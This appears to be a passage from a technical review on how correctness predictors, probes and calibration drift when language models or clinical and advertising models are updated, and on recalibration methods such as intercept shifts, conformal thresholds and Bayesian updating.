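That seems to conflict with the results of Wang and colleagues, whose adapters transferred well to later checkpoints of the same model. One difference is that Liu and colleagues trained a new output layer for the prediction, while Wang and colleagues used the model's existing one and found in early experiments that this choice was crucial for transfer.

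Liu and colleagues also deliberately damaged a checkpoint by adding random noise to its weights. With the stronger noise, the model's average success rate fell from 49.8% to 29.2%, but the probe's average prediction fell only from 51.6% to 45.6%, so its overestimate grew from 2 to 16 percentage points. The probe's AUROC, which measures how well it ranks, fell from 0.789 to 0.760, so a developer who monitored AUROC alone would have seen a minor decline.

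The predictions lost less accuracy on Apertus 8B, another open model. The mean squared error of the oldest probe, trained at step 400,000, rose from 0.080 on that checkpoint to 0.138 on the last one, and its AUROC fell from 0.781 to 0.743. A probe trained on the last checkpoint had an error of 0.109 there, so about half of the increase would have occurred even with a new probe. A probe trained at step 1,194,000 did worse than the oldest one, with an error of 0.160 on the last checkpoint.

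### Successive fine-tuning and prediction sets

Fine-tuning a finished model on one task after another is closer to what many companies do than pre-training is. In *Continual Calibration*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) fine-tuned five models from the Pythia, Llama 3 and Mistral families on sequences of tasks. They measured accuracy, ECE and how reliable the models' prediction sets remained.

A prediction set lists the options that a model can't rule out. Its construction, called conformal prediction, has three steps:

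1. For each question in a calibration set, compute −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the right option.
2. Choose a threshold that about 90% of these scores don't exceed.
3. For a new question, list every option whose score is at or below the threshold.

With a threshold of 1.6, for example, the set contains every option with a probability of at least 0.20. Coverage in this experiment is how often the set contains the right option, not the share of answers accepted without review. The target coverage was 90%.

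If fine-tuning lowers the correct option's probability from 0.25 to 0.15, that option drops out of the prediction set, but accuracy doesn't change if the model's first choice was already wrong. Across seven sequences of classification and multiple-choice tasks, coverage under the old thresholds fell by an average of 20.6 percentage points, while accuracy fell by 5.4. In the most extreme case, Llama 3 8B's coverage fell from 0.92 to 0.61, while its accuracy fell by only three points. Shihab and colleagues plot expected calibration error (ECE) for one model, Pythia 1.4B, and its calibration error rose most on the MNLI task.

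In the most striking example, also on MNLI, Pythia 1.4B's coverage fell from 0.87 to 0.34 after it trained on the unrelated task of classifying the sentiment of film reviews, while its accuracy changed by only two points. But the model had little accuracy to lose, because MNLI has three options and its accuracy before this training was 0.30, no better than guessing. A model that is guessing can reach 90% coverage only by listing nearly all the options, so good coverage would not have been very informative here.

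Shihab and colleagues found that the change in accuracy explained 18% of the variation in lost coverage across tasks and training steps, while the largest shift in the cumulative distribution of the scores explained 89%. The second figure is high partly by construction, because coverage, the share of scores at or below the threshold, is itself one point on that distribution.

### Two ways to replay stored examples

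Experience replay mixes old training examples into each new round of fine-tuning. When Llama 3 8B was fine-tuned on a mixed sequence of tasks, replaying 5% of the old data cut the accuracy loss from 8.3 to 1.7 percentage points. Coverage still fell by 22.8 points, compared with 33.1 without replay.

Shihab and colleagues propose calibration replay instead. This method keeps 200 labelled examples per task out of training, scores them with the updated model, and sets a new threshold for each task. The table compares it with other corrections on the same sequence.

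| Threshold after the update | Coverage loss (points) |
|---|---|
| Old threshold | 33.1 |
| One new threshold, from the latest task only | 12.8 |
| A separate temperature for each task | 11.4 |
| One new threshold, from all tasks together | 5.6 |
| A new threshold for each task, 200 stored examples | 1.8 |
| A new threshold for each task, 1,000 fresh examples | 1.1 |

A single threshold for all tasks guarantees 90% coverage only across the mixture of tasks, so one task can have 95% and another 85%. Separate thresholds guarantee an average of at least 90% on each task if the stored examples and new questions come from the same source. With 200 examples, chance moves the actual coverage by about two points either way, which is close to the remaining loss.

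New thresholds don't change the model, so they can't recover lost accuracy. But one of the study's tables gives an accuracy loss of 1.9 points with calibration replay on this sequence, while another gives 8 points. The 8-point figure is the plausible one because it matches the loss with ordinary fine-tuning.

The same idea would take more work for a correctness predictor. In a multiple-choice task, the stored label is the right option, which stays valid after the model is updated. A correctness label describes one model's answer, so the stored questions need new answers and grades after each update, as with a fixed audit set.

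### Quantization and fine-tuning

Some updates carry more risk than others. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear classifiers on two open models' hidden states and froze them before updating the models. The classifiers flagged things such as harmful requests and personal information rather than predicting correctness.

In Duan's experiments, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 1.9% of cases after quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. It fell by that much in 43% to 54% of cases after fine-tuning, depending on the method. A correctness probe also reads hidden states, so fine-tuning the target model is a much stronger reason to retest the probe than quantizing it. AUROC measures ranking, so these results don't show whether calibration changed.

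## What records of deployed predictors in medicine and advertising show about drift and updating

Medicine and advertising have large sets of dated predictions with dated outcomes, which are scarce for language models. Databases record whether and when a patient develops kidney injury or a user clicks on an advertisement. Many of the predictors are logistic regressions, so they can drift in the same ways as a logistic correctness predictor and be repaired with the same methods. Most of the studies run stored records through a model instead of observing a live system, so researchers can compare several models and updates on the same cases.

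Drift in a deployed predictor can cause harm. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* gives the example of a widely used sepsis predictor that raised more alerts early in the COVID-19 pandemic. The extra alerts probably disrupted care.

### Ten years of kidney injury predictions

Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, fitted seven models, including regressions, a random forest and a neural network, to admissions from 2003 at US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals. Each model estimated the probability that a patient would develop acute kidney injury in hospital. The researchers then applied the unchanged models to admissions from the following nine years.

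The models continued to rank patients about as well as before, with an AUROC of about 0.75 throughout, according to *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, which reviews the study. But all seven overestimated the risk, by an amount that grew over the years for the regressions and stayed small for the random forest and the neural network.

Over the same period, the share of patients who developed kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. A model that kept predicting the old average would have overstated the risk by about a quarter. Davis and colleagues found that the growth in overestimates closely followed this fall, and that the differences between models coincided with changes in how the predictors related to kidney injury.

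*Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (Davis, 2017) reports a similar pattern for deaths within 30 days of admission. In that study, a logistic regression with a penalty on squared weights drifted about as little as the random forest, so the logistic formula alone can't explain why most of the regressions did worse.

EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery, drifted much further. The same review reports that across 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, observed mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, while the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. The model overstated the risk by a factor of 1.4 at the start and 2.7 at the end.

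A correctness predictor could go wrong in the same way if a language model improved while its users started asking harder questions. The predicted chance of error would then rise while the observed error rate fell.

### Dynamic calibration curves

An ordinary calibration curve describes one fixed batch of outcomes. Davis's *Stabilizing Calibration of Clinical Prediction Models in Non-Stationary Environments* develops a curve that changes with each new outcome. The method adjusts the curve's parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss on that case. Older cases gradually lose their influence, so the curve shows the recent relation between predicted and observed risk.

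The distance between a prediction and the calibration curve estimates the current calibration error at that level of risk. A second component keeps these errors in a window of adjustable length and checks whether they have increased. If they have, it raises an alarm and drops the older cases. The remaining cases can be used to update the model, whereas sequential tests only raise an alarm. In simulations, the remaining cases were mainly from after the drift began.

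Davis adds a test for choosing between recalibrating and refitting the model. It recommends the simpler update unless the more complex one would perform better.

### Ten days of advertising clicks

In *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (October 2026), Liu studied predictions of click-through rate (CTR), the share of displayed advertisements that users click on. The data came from the advertising company Avazu and covered 40.4 million ad displays over ten days in October 2014. Users clicked on 17% of the displayed ads.

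Liu trained a logistic regression and two neural networks on five days of data and tested them on the next four days, then repeated this with both periods moved one day later. The table gives the ECE of the logistic regression, averaged over three training runs.

| Test day after training | Trained on 21–25 October | Trained on 22–26 October |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.0091 | 0.0095 |
| Second | 0.0116 | 0.0099 |
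| Third | 0.0082 | 0.0073 |
| Fourth | 0.0057 | 0.0107 |

Calibration error did not grow steadily with time since training. With the earlier training window, the model was best calibrated on the last day. It predicted too few clicks on the first three days and too many on the fourth. The neural networks' calibration error did not grow steadily either, and its pattern changed from one training run to the next.

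Liu also fitted Platt and isotonic maps to data from the six hours before each test period. Recalibration usually helped where the original model was poorly calibrated, in the best case cutting the ECE from 0.0098 to 0.0038. But it made the ECE worse in 14 to 17 of 48 cases, depending on the training run, including some where the original ECE was fairly high.

Too little data is an unlikely cause, because each six-hour period contained at least 620,000 displays. The worst case suggests instead that the bias changed direction. On the evening of 28 October, the logistic regression's predictions were 0.71 percentage points too low on average, so the Platt map raised them. The next day, they would have been 0.31 points too high without correction. The map increased that error and raised the ECE from 0.0054 to 0.0112.

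Maps fitted to the preceding 12 hours did much better. On the last three test days, they made the ECE worse in only 3 to 5 of 36 cases, compared with 13 to 17 for six hours and 9 to 11 for 24 hours. Liu also cut the 12-hour samples to about 93,000 displays, the number in a single hour. Maps fitted to these smaller samples kept 88% of the full 12-hour maps' advantage over maps fitted to the most recent hour. Someone who can grade only 200 answers should therefore probably spread them over different times and kinds of request instead of grading the latest 200.

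Liu could not explain why 24 hours did worse than 12, because the age of the data and the time of day changed together. Liu also found no reliable way to tell in advance when recalibration would help. Recalibrating only when the recent ECE was high did no better on the second set of test days than always using isotonic regression.

These models were nearly calibrated to begin with, so recalibration had little error to remove. In the tables for the first training run, the ECE never exceeds 0.012, compared with 0.13 for the updated 100-answer example. Recalibration also had little effect on profits in a simulated auction, changing them by between −0.21% and +0.26%.

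The advertising results are compatible with the medical ones. Kidney injury became rarer over nine years, which pushed the errors in one direction. Click rates rise and fall within days, and ten days of data are too few to reveal a slow trend. The medical records give reason to expect drift over years, and the advertising data show that a recent sample can poorly predict the next day.

### Updating methods and the data they need

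An operator can correct a drifting predictor by methods that range from changing a single number to refitting the whole predictor. The table lists these methods roughly in order of how many labels they need.

| Update | What it estimates | What it can correct |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept only | One number | Predictions that are too high or too low overall |
| Intercept and slope | Two numbers | Predictions that are also too extreme or too close together |
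| Isotonic regression | One value per block of scores | Errors that vary along the range of scores |
| Full refit | An intercept and a weight for every feature | Features whose relation to the outcome has changed |

Updating a predictor on more data usually means including older data. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* tested several of these updates on models for hospitalised COVID-19 patients and selected a sliding window of the latest 2,000 patients. Suppose a system gets 100 labels a month and its accuracy, now about 80%, rises by one percentage point each month. An estimate from the latest month's labels is on average about half a point too low, with a standard error of 4 points. Using six months of labels reduces the standard error to 1.6 points, but the estimate is then on average about 3 points too low.

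*Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* compared updating methods on records of lung transplant patients. Frequent recalibration performed best, and its results depended least on the length of the window and the time between updates.

Bayesian online updating can start with the first label. In *Bayesian logistic regression for online recalibration and revision of risk prediction models*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2021) begin with a probability distribution over the intercept and slope, centred on their initial estimates. Each new outcome shifts this distribution by Bayes' rule. The total shift is small after a few labels but can be large after many consistent ones. A second version, MarBLR, assumes that the true intercept and slope sometimes change, so it adapts faster when old data no longer apply.

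Feng and colleagues prove a limit on how much their updating method can raise the average log loss above that of the unchanged predictor, whatever the sequence of outcomes. In their recalibration experiments, they set the initial distribution so that this limit was at most 5% of the original predictor's loss. The guarantee covers only the average over the whole period, and in their simulations calibration briefly got worse at the start.

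They also replayed 108,002 admissions to a San Francisco hospital system from 2012 to 2020, using a model that predicted chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). COPD diagnoses became rarer over this period. On a calibration index where 0 is perfect, the unchanged model averaged 1.53, the first Bayesian version 0.69 and MarBLR 0.45. AUROC was almost the same for all three, at 0.904 to 0.907. Repeatedly refitting the underlying model raised AUROC to 0.924 but left the index at 0.66. Combining the original and refitted models through MarBLR gave an AUROC of 0.925 and an index of 0.48.

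### Repairing the 100-answer example

The update in the 100-answer example raised the target model's accuracy from 60% to 82%, while the predictor's probabilities stayed the same. The simplest repair adds the change in the log-odds of the base rate to every logit:

ln(0.82/0.18) − ln(0.60/0.40) = 1.52 − 0.41 = 1.11

For an answer with a predicted probability of 0.6, the shift raises the logit from 0.41 to 1.52, which corresponds to a probability of 0.82. The last column of the table uses a slightly smaller shift, chosen to make the average prediction equal the new accuracy.

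| | Unchanged | Share correct | Shift of 1.11 | Shift of 0.92 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 answers | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 30 answers | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| 20 answers | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Average | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| ECE | 0.13 | | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Brier score | 0.139 | | 0.118 | 0.117 |

One number removes most of the calibration error and raises the skill score from 0.06 to 0.20. AUROC stays at 0.80.

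The shift of 1.11 is slightly too large because it ignores the predictor's earlier error. Before the update, the average prediction was 0.69, but 60% of the answers were correct. Comparing the new accuracy with the predictor's current average is safer than comparing it with the old base rate. For EuroSCORE, the log-odds of the observed death rate fell by only about 0.4. But its predictions had been too high from the start and had risen since, so by the end they needed a shift of about −1.0.

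With 100 labels, the standard error of the shift is about 0.29, which is too large to distinguish a shift of 0.92 from one of 1.11. The difference could still matter to a system that accepts answers with a predicted probability of 0.8 or above. A shift of 1.11 moves the middle group to 0.82 and raises coverage from 50% to 80%, with 90% of the accepted answers correct. A shift of 0.92 moves that group only to 0.79, so coverage stays at 50%.

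### A simulation of single and quarterly updates

Tanner, Keogh and colleagues compared one-time and quarterly updates of a survival model in a simulation (*Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment*, 2023). They generated 600 data sets for each scenario and fitted the original model to 10,000 simulated people in each data set. New data arrived every quarter, and they tested each updated model on the next quarter's data.

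In one scenario, the event rate fell from 5% to 2% a year. Without updates, the model's average prediction moved further from the observed rate each quarter. A single update helped at some points, depending on its date, but quarterly updates kept predictions closer to the observed rate overall. Ranking was equally good with every method, including no update. In the scenario where nothing changed, updating made calibration slightly worse because the new estimates added noise without correcting anything.

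The simulation supports repeated updating when the change continues. It can't show how often real conditions change this way, because Tanner and colleagues chose the simulated changes.

### When a shift is not enough

In another simulated scenario, a new treatment reached a growing share of the population. Tanner and colleagues measured the error in predicted risk with a calibration intercept, which should be 0. In the version with new patients each month, the calibration intercept was between −0.58 and −1.18 without updates and between −0.25 and −0.33 with quarterly intercept updates. These updates lower everyone's predicted risk by the same amount, so they can't represent a treatment that protects only the people who receive it. Refitting and Bayesian updating, which could use treatment as a new feature, kept the calibration intercept within 0.02 of 0.

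A language model that improves at mathematics but not at history causes the same problem. A refit can correct it only if the predictor has a feature for the subject and there are enough labels from each subject. When Tanner and colleagues simulated a treatment that depended on both age and a rare illness, only 5% to 32% of the data sets had enough cases for a refit, depending on the quarter.

A shared map can also fit the largest group best. In a simulation by Feng and colleagues, one map for all patients gave an average calibration index of 0.59 in a subgroup with 20% of the patients and 0.18 in the larger subgroup. Letting the map differ by subgroup improved the smaller subgroup's index to 0.50 but worsened the larger subgroup's to 0.23.

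As with the evening clicks, a baseline correction can be fitted to conditions that are about to change. Tanner and colleagues predicted deaths from COVID-19 using the health records of one million people in the UK. They reset the model's baseline risk using data from August to October 2020 and tested it on November to January. The calibration intercept was 3.16, which means roughly 24 times as many people died as predicted. The original spring model, left unchanged, had an intercept of 0.56. Refitting and Bayesian updating gave intercepts within 0.04 of zero, but those models also used regional infection rates as an extra feature.

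### What carries over to language models

The repairs are calculated the same way for a language model's answers as for patients, but disease rates usually change over months or years, whereas a language model can change from one request to the next. A sliding window that spans the switch mixes two models' answers. If 300 of the last 400 labels come from an old model that is right 60% of the time and 100 from a new one that is right 82% of the time, the window's accuracy is 65.5%, which matches neither model's accuracy. The operator should fit the new intercept only to the new model's answers.

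*When to Retrain after Drift* (Fujiwara, Matsubara and Sakurai) proposes a test for how much data a predictor needs after a sudden change. The test relies on patterns in streams produced by dynamical systems, where the current state helps predict the next one. A stream of unrelated questions from different users may not have such patterns.

An operator who knows when the language model will be replaced can test the new one on a set of audit questions before it goes into service, whereas a hospital can't observe next year's patients in advance. Reusing the correctness labels from the old model's answers would be risky because the new model may answer differently. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) cites a study in which GPT-4 chose a different answer 25.5% of the time when researchers repeated a radiology exam several months later. Some of those differences may come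 from randomness in generation rather than a change in the model.

The features are also less stable than a patient's age, because a language-model update can change the scale of several features at once, each by a different amount. Correcting the final score can't adjust the features' relative weights, so the predictor needs a full refit at the point when the operator has the fewest labels from the new model.

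Deaths and clicks are recorded events, but correctness labels often come from a judging model, which can also change. In the earlier example, the new grader accepts 20% of the wrong answers, so an operator who trusted its labels would raise the base-rate log-odds by 0.35 even though the answers had not improved.

Feng and colleagues note that in medicine, a prediction can influence the treatment a patient receives and so change the outcome. A doctor who acts on a warning may prevent the illness, which makes the warning look like a mistake. Correctness predictors mostly avoid this problem, because predicting that a finished answer is wrong doesn't change whether it is wrong. The operator can still grade the answer afterwards and use the label for the next update.
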